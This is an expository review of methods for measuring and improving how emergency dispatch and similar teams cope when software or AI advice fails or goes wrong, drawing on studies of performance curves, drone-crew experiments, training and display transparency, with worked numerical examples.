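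Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method maps how ordinary variation in one activity affects others. Analysts list the functions the work requires, such as "report an ambulance's position" and "choose an ambulance". For each one, they describe its input and output, what must be true before it starts, the resources it uses, what controls it, and its time limits. They then link the functions and ask what happens if one is late or inaccurate.

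In the invented outage, crews have to radio their positions every 10 minutes. After the coach crash, busy crews report late, so dispatchers start calling to ask where they are. These calls occupy the radio channel that other crews need for their own reports, which makes more reports late. The small delays reinforce one another even though nobody has made a serious mistake.

*Evaluation of work-as-done* describes a study by Aguilera and colleagues that applied the method to an oil spill. They modelled how a command centre assesses the spill, plans its response and carries it out, and how people adjust when procedures don't fit or resources run short.

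A map of this kind might have shown London's ambulance service that delays would cause repeat calls, which would cause further delays. But it would not have shown how many calls would start the loop. The result also depends on which functions the analysts include, so two groups could draw different maps of the same control room. The method is therefore better for finding weak points than for scoring a team.

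### Efficiency and redundancy in communication

In *Quantitative resilience assessment in emergency response* (2019), Klimek, Varga and colleagues used data on communication networks to study how emergency organisations adapt in a crisis. When something unexpected happened, the affected units concentrated on talking directly to one another instead of up and down the chain of command. This created bottlenecks and made the network less efficient. Klimek and colleagues conclude that efficiency, vulnerability and redundancy generally trade off against one another.

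A small invented network illustrates the trade-off. Suppose six units communicate only through one coordinator. There are six links, and each unit has to keep only one contact informed, but if the coordinator's line fails, nobody can reach anyone. If each unit also talks to two others in a ring, there are 12 links and all six can stay in touch without the coordinator, but each unit now has to keep three contacts informed.

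A fall in efficiency during a crisis may therefore result partly from adapting. An assessor who looked only at delays might conclude that the organisations were failing and miss that they were becoming less dependent on one contact. However, the bottlenecks were real, and extra communication does not always help. Dispatchers who make five calls to confirm the same road closure, for example, have less time for patients.

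### What a computer simulation would need

Simulation would allow researchers to repeat an outage thousands of times, which no service could do with real callers. Keller and IJtsma (2021), in *Requirements for Computational Approaches to Analyzing Resilience in Human-Machine Teams*, set out what such a model would need:

- It should treat people and machines as one joint cognitive system.
- It should include the ways in which their activities depend on each other.
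- It should represent how the work unfolds over time.
- It should help designers to explore possible arrangements.

A simple model of the invented outage might double the time each assignment takes. That model would miss the first six minutes, when dispatchers were using old positions without knowing it, and the radio calls that delayed other crews. To include these effects, it would need rules for when people notice a fault, whom they contact and which tasks they drop.

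Those rules are also the hardest part to get right. If simulated dispatchers can do only what a programmer has listed, they cannot invent an inbox or ask residents for boats. A simulation can probably compare known fallbacks well, but it is much less suited to testing whether a team could cope with unforeseen events. Keller and IJtsma's paper is theoretical and does not test a model against a real team.

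### Does a higher score predict better performance?

None of these methods has been shown to predict which teams will do better in a later incident, which is the most important consideration for a service choosing between them.

| Method | What it judges | Data needed | Agreement between raters | Has a higher score predicted better performance later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction Episode Analysis | Exchanges about one subject within a team | Recordings and detailed coding | 72% and 74% | Not tested; no overall score |
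| Interviews after Harvey | Experiences from several teams | Interviews sorted by theme | No figure | Not tested; no score |
| Resilience Analysis Grid | An organisation's four abilities | Answers from staff | Unclear | No known evidence from emergency services |
| Functional Resonance Analysis Method | Links between activities | Descriptions of normal work | Unclear | No score to test |
| Klimek and colleagues' network analysis | Communication among emergency organisations | Data on who communicates with whom | Unclear | No known evidence |
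| Simulation | A modelled team of people and machines | Tasks, links between them, and timing | Not applicable | Not tested |

The closest evidence comes from performance within a single exercise. For *Information Sharing and Decision-Making in Multidisciplinary Crisis Management Teams*, Uitdewilligen and Waller (2018) filmed 12 teams during a simulated traffic accident with leaking chemicals at the Port of Rotterdam. They coded the communication in 10-second intervals, separating facts from interpretations. The order in which people shared information predicted performance, but the amount did not. This fits the tornado exercises, where the number of exchanges was not very informative by itself. The sample was small, and the study did not follow the teams into a later emergency.

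Research on automated systems for emergencies has similar gaps. In the preprint *Emergency Response Automation (ERA) as a Safety-Critical System*, Liu, Chu and Feng (2026) reviewed 198 studies published between 2010 and 2025. They found too little stress-testing under uncertainty, inadequate design for safe failure, and weak support for people working with automation.

Liu and colleagues also graded the evidence, giving each study up to two points on each of five criteria: how well its results apply elsewhere, how fully it reports safety figures such as delays and recovery time, whether it has a comparison, how varied its conditions are, and how clearly it reports its methods. A total of 8 to 10 counts as high. Two reviewers graded the studies separately, and their agreement on a sample of one in five was strong (kappa = 0.86).

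But a study can get a high grade without measuring recovery. A study with one point for an incomplete set of safety figures and full marks for everything else would score 9, even if it never reported how long the system took to recover. The grades also rate studies rather than emergency teams, so they do not show which team is more resilient.

To test whether a resilience score predicts how well dispatch centres cope without their software, researchers could score a group of centres, switch off the software in each during an unannounced exercise, and compare the scores with the delays and errors that followed. Ideally, the assessors measuring the delays and errors would not know the scores. With twenty centres, the study could detect only a fairly strong relationship, because the correlation would have to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant. Real outages would be a better test,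 but they are rare and differ in length and timing, so collecting enough could take years.

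## How can loss and recovery after a software failure be put into numbers?

The most direct way to quantify loss and recovery is to measure a team's performance before a failure, then track how far it falls and how soon it recovers. Researchers working with simulated drone crews have instead measured how much a team changes its behaviour after a failure. Either approach can give the same score to teams that coped very differently. The studies that tested these approaches on people working with AI all used experimental tasks rather than emergency work.

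### The performance curve

Researchers who study infrastructure damage often graph performance over time. The line falls after a disturbance and usually rises again. Most call this graph a resilience curve, and many cite Bruneau and colleagues (2003). *A resilience glossary shaped by context* (2023) recommends "performance curve" because the graph shows performance, not resilience. A single curve describes only one event. According to *Do we practice what we preach?* (2024), several curves from different disturbances reveal more about a system's general capacity to cope.

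*Causal resilience curves* (2023), a study of metro disruptions, lists four kinds of measures that researchers take from a resilience curve: how far performance falls, how long it stays down, the total loss over time, and how fast performance falls or recovers. These measures can rank the same disruptions differently. *Resilience as a Dynamical Property of Risk Trajectories in CPSoS* (2026) notes that the greatest deviation alone does not show how long a disturbance lasted or the total loss it caused.

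Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, adapts the curve to people who receive advice from AI. His Resilience Stress Test starts with a task that matters, such as setting the right priority for a call, and measures how well people do it before the AI gets worse. This is the baseline. The calculation then has five parts:

- **Relative performance:** performance in each period after the change, divided by the baseline.
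- **Deepest drop:** 1 minus the lowest relative performance.
- **Average loss:** the average of (1 − relative performance) over all periods, counting any period above the baseline as zero loss.
- **Function retained:** 1 minus the average loss.
- **Recovery time:** the first period from which performance stays at or above a chosen fraction of the baseline, such as 90%.

If researchers can measure performance continuously, the average loss is the area between the curve and the baseline, divided by the length of the observation:

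L = (1/T) ∫ max(0, 1 − p(t)) dt

Here p(t) is relative performance at time t, and T is how long the researchers watch.

Recovery time is better measured to 90% restoration than to full restoration, because the time until the last repair can vary too much to describe a typical event. *How long is a resilience event in a transmission system?* (2022) found this in North American power failures and recommends measuring the time to 90% or 95% restoration.

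### Two invented teams

Suppose two dispatch teams normally set the correct priority in 90% of calls. Their software starts giving bad advice, and researchers measure each team's accuracy in five one-hour windows.

| | Correct in each window | Deepest drop | Function retained | Back to 90% of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 60%, 70%, 80%, 90%, 90% | 0.33 | 0.87 | Window 4 |
| Team B | 80%, 80%, 80%, 80%, 80% | 0.11 | 0.89 | Never |

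Team A's relative performance in the first window is 60/90, or 0.67, so its loss is 0.33. Its losses in the five windows are 0.33, 0.22, 0.11, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.13, and subtracting that from 1 gives 0.87. Team B loses 0.11 in every window.

Team B has the smaller drop and retains slightly more function, but it never recovers. Team A has a dangerous first hour and then solves the problem. A manager who saw only the function retained would miss this difference and think that the teams had coped about equally well.

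Which team ranks higher also depends on how long the researchers watch. If both teams keep performing as they did in the fifth window, they tie after six windows. After 10 windows, Team A has retained 0.93 and Team B still has 0.89.

Recovery time depends heavily on the threshold. Here the threshold is 81%, which is 90% of the baseline, so Team B misses it by one percentage point with a score of 80%. If it had scored 82% in every window, it would have counted as recovered from the start. If each window contained 100 calls, the 95% confidence interval around 80% would run from about 71% to 87%, so chance alone could determine whether Team B is recorded as recovering immediately or not at all.

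Averaging over time also leaves out the number of calls. With 100 calls an hour, Team A makes 60 more mistakes than usual over the five hours and Team B makes 50. But if a major incident brings 300 calls in the first hour, Team A makes 120 extra mistakes and Team B makes 70. An emergency service would do better to weight each window by the number of calls in it, and probably to count mistakes on the most urgent calls separately.

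### Choosing the baseline

A team can score well because it performed poorly before the failure. If a third team falls from 50% to 45% of calls correct and stays there, it retains 0.90 of its function, more than Team A or Team B, although it gets more than half its calls wrong. Reports therefore need to give the percentages as well as the ratios.

The retention score also depends on whether the baseline includes help from the software. Suppose a dispatcher is right in 70% of calls alone and 90% with software. If the software goes down and accuracy falls to 70%, the dispatcher has retained 0.78 of assisted performance and all of unaided performance. Callers experience the drop, but it does not mean that the dispatcher's own skill has declined. Liu allows either baseline, so two studies could report very different scores for the same outage.

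Random variation tends to make a steady team look worse on the deepest drop and the function retained, because windows above the baseline do not offset those below it. If a team's true accuracy stays at 90% and is measured in five windows of 10 calls each, there is about a 30% chance that at least one window will have seven or fewer correct answers. The deepest drop would then be at least 0.22, although nothing had gone wrong.

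A curve can also measure the wrong thing. In the invented dispatch outage, staff worked from frozen vehicle positions for six minutes before anybody noticed. They presumably still assigned ambulances as quickly as usual then, so a curve of assignment speed would show no loss until they switched to paper. Speed would then fall by half, even though using paper was safer than relying on outdated positions.

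### One wrong recommendation at a time

Software that mostly works but occasionally gives bad advice produces no long dip in performance to measure. For this case Liu proposes three numbers, which use only the decisions where the AI was wrong:

- the share of correct answers before people saw the advice
- the share of correct answers after they saw it
- the difference between the two.

For example, dispatchers might judge 50 calls on which the software is wrong. They are right about 35 before seeing its advice and 28 afterwards. Their accuracy falls by 14 percentage points, from 70% to 56%. A manager who knew only the 56% could not tell how much of the error came from the advice and how much from difficult calls.

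This calculation needs the dispatcher's first answer, which is as hard to obtain here as it is for the reliance measures of Schemmer and colleagues. It also does not work for an outage, because the software gives no advice while it is down.

### Results from five public datasets

Liu applied the measures to five existing experiments, none from an emergency service, with 1,074 participants in total. Three of the experiments show how much people's accuracy changed when the AI was wrong.

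| Task | Participants | Correct before wrong advice | Correct after it | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging art | 244 | 51.2% | 34.0% | −17.2 |
| Dermatology | 223 | 51.0% | 43.9% | −7.1 |
| Planning trips | 258 | 47.3% | 45.7% | −1.6 |

The dermatology participants, who averaged 15.5 years' experience in the field, lost less than the non-experts who judged art. Their expertise may explain this, but the tasks also differed. The dermatology participants were cautious about all advice, and on average corrected only 10% of their own mistakes when the AI was right.

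People who resist bad advice may resist good advice too. In the art task, participants who did better when the AI was wrong tended to do worse when it was right (ρ = −0.42, where −1 is a fully reversed ranking). People who ignored the software entirely would score best on a test that included only wrong advice. Liu therefore recommends also reporting performance under normal conditions.

The trip-planning results show why the harm from wrong advice should be measured against people's first answers. Final accuracy after wrong advice ranged from 20.9% to 72.1% across six versions of the task, but the accuracy of first answers already varied by nearly as much. After Liu accounted for this, there was no longer clear evidence that wrong advice was more harmful in more complex tasks.

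In the logical reasoning experiment, which had 249 participants, a tutorial reduced the average error in people's estimates of their own performance from 1.67 to 1.14 among those who had misjudged it. But the tutorial made no clear difference to decision accuracy when the AI was wrong (estimated effect −1.4 percentage points, 95% confidence interval −8.9 to 6.0).

Only the fifth experiment, with 100 participants, followed people through a lasting change in the quality of an AI's advice. Each participant made 30 chess decisions with advice from the AI. For one group, the share of good advice fell from 80% to 20% after the twentieth decision. That group's final choices were correct 69.6% of the time in the 10 decisions before the change, 20.8% in the next five and 32.8% in the last five.

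Dividing the last two figures by 69.6% gives relative performance of 0.30 and 0.47. The deepest drop is therefore 0.70, and the function retained is the average of the two, 0.385. Liu then looked at the 48 players in the group whose own baseline was at least 30%, because dividing by a very small baseline gives unstable scores. Only four of them got back to 90% of their baseline.

The players' first answers, before they saw the advice, did not collapse in the same way, so most of the loss must have come from the advice. Their 20.8% accuracy right after the change is close to the AI's 20%, which suggests that many kept following its advice. But the baseline came from a period of good advice, so part of the drop is the loss of that help. The function retained rises to 0.44 if all 20 earlier decisions are the baseline. Ten decisions are too few to show whether the players would eventually have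 recovered.

Liu had already inspected these datasets while developing the method. The results show that researchers can calculate the scores and that the scores change as expected in response to a known change, but not that someone who scores well in one test will cope better with the next failure.

### A drone crew with a hidden experimenter

Performance curves show that a team's performance fell, but not how the team responded. In *Dynamical Measurement of Team Resilience*, Grimm, Gorman and colleagues (2023) tried to measure this response directly. In the first of their two experiments, 22 teams flew a simulated drone to photograph a series of targets.

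Each team had a navigator who planned the route, a photographer, and a pilot who controlled speed, altitude and direction. The navigator and photographer were volunteers aged 18 to 36. The pilot was a trained experimenter in another room who followed a script and communicated by text chat, but the volunteers thought it was an autonomous program. This setup, called a Wizard of Oz experiment, allowed the researchers to make the supposed program fail in the same ways for every team.

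The teams flew 10 missions of 40 minutes each, in two sessions a week or two apart. There were no planned failures in the first mission. Most of the later ones included one failure of each of these kinds:

- **Automation failures** removed information from a screen. For example, the pilot could no longer see the required altitude and speed, so the others had to send them. These failures lasted 300 or 420 seconds.
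- **Autonomy failures** were mistakes by the supposed program. It asked for the same information again and again, left a target before the photographer was ready, or misunderstood a message. These lasted 420 seconds.

Dispatch centres could have similar problems. Vehicle positions might disappear from a screen, or a voice agent might keep asking a caller for an address it already has.

### Measuring how much a team reorganises

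Every second, the computer recorded signals about who was sending or reading messages, which controls people were changing and what the aircraft was doing. Each distinct combination of signals counted as one state of the team. Grimm and colleagues then calculated the entropy of the states in a moving window of 120 seconds. Entropy measures variety, and its formula is:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

p is the share of the window the team spent in a particular state, and the sum covers all the states that occurred. The table shows the calculation for windows of only eight seconds, with one letter for each second's state.

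| States | Shares | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| AAAAAAAA | 1 | 0 |
| AAAABBCD | 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/8 | 1.75 |
| ABCDABCD | 1/4 each | 2 |
| ABCDEFGH | 1/8 each | 3 |

The entropy in the second row is (1/2 × 1) + (1/4 × 2) + (1/8 × 3) + (1/8 × 3) = 1.75. A team that keeps doing the same thing has an entropy of zero, and one that never repeats a state has the highest possible value.

Grimm and colleagues interpret a rise in entropy as reorganisation, because the team is trying more combinations of actions. They marked values outside a 99% confidence interval as unusual and took three times from the start of each failure:

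- the time to the first unusual value, when the team begins to respond
- the time to the most extreme value, when it is changing its behaviour most
- the time to the last unusual value, after which it has settled.

If entropy first becomes unusual 50 seconds after a screen fails, peaks at 130 seconds and is last unusual at 210 seconds, the team's three times are 50, 130 and 210 seconds. Grimm and colleagues expected teams with shorter times to perform better.

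They calculated the same times for a measure of novelty. A program used similar earlier moments to predict how entropy would change over the next 20 seconds, and novelty was the difference between the predicted and actual entropy.

### What the drone experiment found

Entropy was higher during failures than in routine flight, and highest during autonomy failures, so it seems to be a reasonable signal that something has disturbed the team. But it did not distinguish good teams from bad ones, since it rose by similar amounts in teams with high, medium and low performance. This makes sense because people methodically trying solutions and people panicking can both produce a lot of variety.

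The timing of changes in entropy was somewhat more informative. Grimm and colleagues scored how efficiently a team dealt with each target, on a scale up to 1,000, based on how long the drone spent close enough to photograph it. During autonomy failures, teams whose aircraft-related entropy changed sooner were more efficient. Efficiency had correlations of −0.32, −0.33 and −0.33 with the times of the first, greatest and last unusual entropy values, so each accounts for only about 10–11% of the variation in efficiency. The three results are so similar that they probably reflect a single relationship.

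Part of that relationship may come from how the measures are defined. A crew that gets its photograph quickly can fly on sooner, which brings forward the changes in the aircraft's speed and heading. Both the efficiency score and the aircraft's entropy depend on this movement, so they could be related even if the crew had not reorganised in any useful way.

The correlations for automation failures were weaker and often in the opposite direction. For example, teams that took longer to reach the first unusual value in the aircraft signals had slightly higher mission scores (r = 0.21). Overall, 25 of the statistically significant correlations linked one of the times to a measure of performance. Faster change was associated with better performance in 12 of them and worse performance in 13.

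### How many of the correlations are chance?

Grimm and colleagues calculated 192 correlations in this experiment, from two kinds of failure, two measures of behaviour, four performance scores, four groups of signals and three points in time. If none of these variables were related, about 10 correlations would still pass the usual 5% level by chance. They report 32. But many of the tests use nearly the same data, so chance results would tend to cluster, which makes 32 weaker evidence of real relationships than it would be if the tests were independent.

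Grimm and colleagues focused on correlations larger than 0.3 in either direction to reduce the risk of chance findings. Of the 192 correlations, only the three between aircraft entropy and efficiency were that large.

Another problem is that the analysis seems to treat every failure as an independent observation, even though each team went through many. One correlation of −0.33, for instance, uses 142 failures from 22 teams. It would be highly significant with 142 independent observations, but not with 22 (P ≈ .13). The strength of the evidence is somewhere in between, because failures in the same team are partly alike.

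### Why two opposite teams both score zero

Grimm and colleagues also calculated a recovery score, which they call ground truth resilience. It is the team's efficiency at the target after the failure minus its efficiency at the one during the failure. One team went from 622 to 935 and scored 313. Another went from 938 to 974 and scored 36, although it was more efficient at both targets.

The table compares three invented teams that normally reach an efficiency of 950. The last column applies Liu's calculation to the same two targets.

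| | During the failure | Next target | Recovery score | Function retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never drops | 950 | 950 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Never recovers | 400 | 400 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Drops, then recovers | 500 | 900 | 400 | 0.74 |

A team that never had a problem and a team that never solved one both score zero, while a team whose efficiency fell a long way before recovering scores highest. Dividing by the team's usual efficiency distinguishes all three cases, which is a clear advantage of having a baseline from before the failure.

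Grimm and colleagues recognise this difficulty and recommend classifying teams by their performance at both targets. Across their two experiments, 29 teams usually did well at both, nine did badly during the failure and well afterwards, and 19 did badly at both. None usually did well and then badly. These numbers add up to 57, although only 52 teams took part, possibly because some teams fell into two groups equally often. Most of the teams would tend to get low recovery scores, either because they did well at both targets or because they did badly at both.

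The recovery score also subtracts efficiency during the autonomy failures, so the calculation itself produces a negative correlation between the two. If efficiency at the two targets were unrelated and equally variable, that correlation would be −0.71. Grimm and colleagues found a correlation of −0.63, which they take as support for their interpretation that some teams were robust and others recovered.

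This also affects the reported link between slower reorganisation and higher recovery scores. In the aircraft signals, the three reorganisation times correlated with the score at 0.30, 0.20 and 0.20. If the times were related to the score only through efficiency during the failure, the other results would imply correlations of about 0.20 to 0.21 (for example, −0.33 × −0.63 = 0.21). Two of the three correlations are therefore almost exactly what the subtraction would produce.

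### When is a change unusual?

Grimm and colleagues calculated the limits for unusual values separately within each failure so that they could measure all three times for every failure. The drawback is that a team can receive a full set of times even if it hardly reacted.

One team's entropy might stay between 2.0 and 2.1 throughout a failure while another's rises from 2 to 5. Both teams would have a peak, and so a time of greatest reorganisation, but only the second would have changed its behaviour much. Limits based on entropy in routine flight would distinguish the two. Some failures would then have no unusual values, which would be useful to know.

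The measurement also stops when the failure ends. A team that is still struggling after 420 seconds cannot have a recorded settling time longer than that, so the worst cases look better than they are. If each window covers the previous 120 seconds, as it would have to in live use, then 10 seconds into a failure the window still includes 110 seconds from before it began, so the measure would change late even if the team reacted at once.

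This does not rule out a real connection between quick reorganisation and good performance. The second experiment, which used more complex failures and also compared different kinds of training, found some larger correlations in the expected direction and others in the opposite direction. Grimm and colleagues say that the large number of correlations makes the results hard to interpret, and suggest an experiment with fewer measures and fewer kinds of failure.

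### What applies to emergency work?

The word "team" covers very different arrangements in this research. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, read 86 papers on human-AI teaming and related work in full. They had classed 74 as likely direct evidence based on titles, abstracts and earlier screening, but moved 36 out of that group after reading them. Some of these studied one person with an AI, and others did not describe who worked with whom.

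Shi and colleagues chose 86 papers to cover a wide range of arrangements of people and AI, so their counts do not show how common each arrangement is in the whole field. Twenty-seven of the papers were about one person and an AI, and 23 were about several people working as peers around one AI. Fourteen of the 27 described their results with terms such as "teamwork" or "coordination", although a single person was involved. Only 20 of the 86 papers specified who could see the AI's output. The coders often disagreed about a paper's arrangement before settling on a final answer.

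Shi and colleagues recommend that, before combining results, researchers compare the people involved, their authority and expertise, how long they work together, who sees the output and what is at stake. The table covers most of these points for the studies in this section and for a typical dispatch centre.

| | Liu's five datasets | Drone crews | Dispatch centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who works together | One person and an AI adviser | Two people and a supposed AI pilot | Call-takers, dispatchers, crews and several programs |
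| Who decides | The person | The pilot flies, but the others can correct it | Usually the dispatcher |
| Time together | A short study | Two long sessions | Often years |
| Result of a mistake | A wrong answer | A lower score | Possible harm to a patient |

The datasets that Liu analysed can therefore support conclusions about how one dispatcher might react to a wrong alert, but not about how a control room would share out the work after an outage. Liu suggests applying the same calculation to a whole team but has not tested this. A team's loss could be larger than individual results indicate if one model gives everyone the same wrong advice, because colleagues would then be less likely to catch each other's errors.

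The drone crews are closer to a control room in one respect, since people had to get information from each other when a screen failed. But they were small volunteer crews with a single task. A dispatcher's entropy might rise because more people are calling, so the measure would have to distinguish a busy shift from a software failure.

### Simulated search and rescue

Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST), a research programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA, used a task much closer to emergency work. In its third study, teams of three searched for victims in the computer game Minecraft. A medic treated the victims, a transporter moved them and an engineer cleared obstacles, according to *Predicting Team Performance from Communications in Simulated Search-and-Rescue* (2025). *Simulating Teams with LLM Agents* (2025) reports that one scenario had 35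 victims.

*Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023) explains that the AI advised the team through the game's chat, based on a live analysis of the team. The advice could concern motivation, coordination or score. *TRIBE* (2026) reports that each team completed two trials of 17 minutes, including two minutes of planning, and that the score depended on the number of rescues.

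It is unclear whether ASIST measured how teams recovered from a planned disturbance. The total number of rescues is not enough to measure recovery, because a team that stopped for five minutes and then caught up could finish with the same total as one that worked steadily. The study also recorded measures of teamwork throughout each trial. Researchers could use these to draw a curve of loss and recovery if they knew exactly when something went wrong, such as when the adviser started to give false information.

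A realistic setting also does not ensure that a task tests the intended ability. *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) criticises ASIST because its AI advisers were supposed to reason about what people were thinking, but the tasks could be solved without such reasoning, and perhaps solved best that way. Similarly, if dispatchers in a resilience exercise can handle every call from memory, switching off the map will show little about how they cope with losing it.

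### Measuring a failure in a dispatch centre

A dispatch centre could use the performance curve in an exercise with recorded or acted calls. It would measure speed and the accuracy of priorities and vehicle choices before and after switching the software off. A comparison group would handle the same calls with the software running, so that a difficult batch of calls would not be mistaken for an effect of the outage. The centre would then report the original figures, the deepest drop, the function retained and the recovery time together.

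Such an exercise would need about 200 calls before the failure and another 200 in the comparison window to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80%. At 100 calls an hour, each window would last two hours, too long to show a recovery that takes 20 minutes. To measure such a recovery, the centre would have to repeat the same short outage with several shifts and combine the results.

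## What helps a team keep working when its software is wrong or absent?

In laboratory tasks, people coped better with faulty software after practising how to share information, and were better at judging its advice when the display explained that advice. Neither approach seems to have been tested with dispatchers. When the software stops completely, staff depend more on having usable paper records, enough people and recent practice.

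### Two short training courses for drone crews

Grimm and colleagues ran a second experiment with the simulated drone, in which a hidden experimenter again played the autonomous pilot. The researchers randomly assigned 30 two-person crews of volunteers to three kinds of training, 10 crews to each. *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2021) reports how well the same crews performed.

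All the training consisted of a slideshow and a 40-minute practice mission:

- **Coordination coaching:** The slides encouraged crews to pass on essential information. In the practice mission, the pilot sent or requested that information after 20 seconds instead of the usual 60, as an example of good teamwork.
- **Trust calibration:** The slides warned that the pilot was still in development and made mistakes. In the practice mission the pilot replied late, and a researcher told the crew to send the message again.
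- **Control:** Crews learned the basic task and saw some filler material.

Johnson and colleagues based the courses on the three best and three worst teams in an earlier experiment. Teams needed to share information quickly when it was missing from a screen, and to keep correcting any mistake the pilot made. The researchers therefore expected coaching to help with missing information and trust calibration with the pilot's mistakes.

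The crews then flew five missions, the first without any planned failures.

| Mission | First failure | Second failure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The photographer's flight data disappear | The pilot keeps asking for information it has received |
| 3 | The pilot's flight data disappear | The pilot uses the wrong speed and altitude |
| 4 | The pilot loses data and also leaves the target too early | The photographer cannot send messages to the pilot |
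| 5 | All the screens shut down one after another | A hijacked pilot flies towards an enemy position and sends false messages |

To overcome most of these failures, a crew had to get a good photograph of the target within a set time. In the hijacking, it also had to report that the drone was off course.

### Did the training improve performance?

Crews coached in coordination overcame more of the pilot's mistakes than control crews did (P = .024), although the researchers had expected coaching to help with a different kind of failure. Training made no clear difference to how well crews handled failures that removed information or cut communication (P = .85). Trust calibration did not improve the response to either kind of failure.

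The result for the pilot's mistakes is based on only three such failures per crew, or about 30 in each group. It also contradicts the original prediction, so another experiment should confirm it before a service designs a course based on it.

Coached crews also photographed targets more efficiently than control crews (P = .007), but not clearly more efficiently than crews with trust calibration. The effect appears to be very small. The reported test statistic, F(2, 934) = 3.20, gives a partial eta squared of (2 × 3.20) ÷ (2 × 3.20 + 934), or 0.007, which means that training explained less than 1% of the variation left after accounting for the other factors. Johnson and colleagues report 0.07, probably because of a misplaced decimal point. The analysis also seems to treat targets photographed by the same crew as largely independent, which would make the P values too small.

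Johnson and colleagues suggest that coaching failed to help with missing information because it taught only the normal sequence of messages. When the photographer could no longer write to the pilot, the crew had to send messages through the navigator, which no group had practised. Similarly, dispatchers who keep one another well informed may still not know whom to ask when the vehicle map disappears.

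The coached crews volunteered more information for each request they made. However, Johnson, Demir and colleagues found in *Training and verbal communications in human autonomy teaming* that this increase appeared to shrink over time. If the increase can fade within a day of missions, emergency staff would probably need regular refreshers.

Training in trust calibration affected what people said about the pilot more than how well they worked with it. After the last mission, crews with this training agreed more strongly with the statement "I trusted the pilot" than either of the other groups. The groups' scores on a longer questionnaire about the pilot's ability, integrity and benevolence did not differ significantly. Because every group had a pilot with the same planned failures, higher trust was not necessarily better calibrated.

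Knowing when to trust the software also did little to help the crews, because only the pilot could fly the drone. They could keep correcting it or give up. This knowledge may matter more to a dispatcher, who can choose another ambulance when they doubt an automatic assignment.

### Why the correlations do not show which training worked

As in their first experiment, Grimm and colleagues tested whether crews that changed their behaviour sooner after a failure performed better, this time separately for each kind of training.

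Among coached crews, those whose communication changed later during automation failures had higher mission scores (r = 0.56 to 0.64), the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Among crews with trust calibration, those whose communication changed sooner were more efficient during automation failures (r = −0.52 to −0.54) and overcame more of them (r ≈ −0.67, using the novelty measure). The researchers also expected trust calibration to strengthen the correlations for the pilot's mistakes, but none of those was significant.

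A strong correlation within a group does not mean that the group performed well. If one group of crews overcame between 20% and 30% of failures, and the quickest crews always did best, its correlation would be strong. Another group might overcome 90% of failures whatever its speed, and have no correlation. The correlations that Grimm and colleagues found for both kinds of failure therefore do not support their description of the coached crews as apparently more resilient. Johnson and colleagues' comparison of failures overcome is much better evidence.

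As in the first experiment, many of these correlations may be due to chance. If Grimm and colleagues tested the same combinations as before in each trained group, chance alone would produce about 19 significant results, but they list only 12. The 12 results form four sets of three nearly identical values, so they probably reflect only four relationships.

Training made no significant difference to how varied the crews' behaviour became, as measured by entropy. The crews reorganised most, with the highest entropy, when the pilot made a simple mistake such as misunderstanding a message, rather than during the failures designed to be more complex. A service planning a drill should therefore not assume that a total blackout is the hardest test for its staff.

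### Explaining the software's advice

Changing the display can help people judge software's advice without a training course. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice*, Tatasciore and Loft (2025) asked people to agree or disagree with software that recommended uninhabited vehicles for missions. When the display showed more of the reasoning behind the advice, people used the advice more accurately, decided faster and found the work easier.

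Some participants also received feedback advising them to take their time and check the display carefully when their trust seemed inappropriate. The feedback did not improve accuracy, with or without the more detailed display. The abstract does not give the size of either effect.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) describes an earlier experiment with 131 students and a similar task. In each of 200 missions, students had up to 25 seconds to choose between two vehicles. The software compared the vehicles on travel time, fuel and how easily others could detect them, and its recommendation was right 75% of the time. The basic display showed how much each factor mattered. The more transparent display also showed which conditions the software had accounted for, such as rain, and how they would affect each vehicle.

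Students again made faster and more accurate decisions with the more transparent display. About half of them also saw whether the software was "somewhat" or "highly" confident in each recommendation, but this made no overall difference. When the stated confidence was lower, these students rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the correct advice. Dispatchers in the Swedish trial hardly reacted to a similar marker.

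The benefit of transparency may depend on how often the software is right. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites two earlier studies in which transparency mainly helped people accept correct advice and made them more inclined to agree with advice in general. In another study, people became worse at rejecting wrong advice.

Suppose an explanation makes dispatchers 5 percentage points more likely to accept any recommendation, right or wrong. If 75 of 100 recommendations are right, they would accept 3.75 more correct ones and 1.25 more wrong ones. With the Copenhagen alerts, of which 17.8% were right, they would accept about 0.9 more correct warnings and 4.1 more false ones per 100 alerts. That could still be worthwhile if each extra true warning led to a faster response to a cardiac arrest, but it would require more ambulances.

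Dispatchers also have less attention for reading, because they are listening to the caller and typing, while the students could look at the display for the whole 25 seconds. A short reason, such as the words that triggered the alert, would probably be more useful than a full account of the model. Dispatchers could also use it to check quickly whether the transcript was right.

### Advice on request and advice after a first answer

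Another option is to show advice only when somebody asks for it. Liu reports that Nair and colleagues (2025) found misleading advice swayed people less when they had requested it than when it appeared unasked, but Liu gives no figures.

The Swedish dispatchers requested their risk scores by pressing a button. This works well for choosing between waiting patients, because the dispatcher knows there is a choice to make. It works poorly for detecting cardiac arrests, because the advice could help most when the dispatcher does not suspect an arrest, which is also when they are least likely to request it.

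Designers can also require people to answer before they see the software's advice. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which interrupts quick acceptance and makes people think for themselves. Liu cites Buçinca and colleagues (2021) as finding that such methods can reduce over-reliance. In Swaroop and colleagues' timed puzzles, answering first also reduced over-reliance, but it added 14 seconds to each puzzle.

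In the earlier example of one call-taker who receives 10 four-minute calls an hour, an extra 14 seconds on every call would raise the average wait from 8 minutes to about 10. A centre could avoid much of this delay by showing the advice only after staff have entered a decision they already record, such as a priority code. But a cardiac arrest warning should not wait for the code, because its main purpose is to speed up recognition.

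| Change | Effect in experiments | Likely cost in a call |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the advice | More accurate and faster decisions | A few seconds of reading while the caller talks |
| Tell people to check more carefully | No gain in accuracy | As long as the extra check takes |
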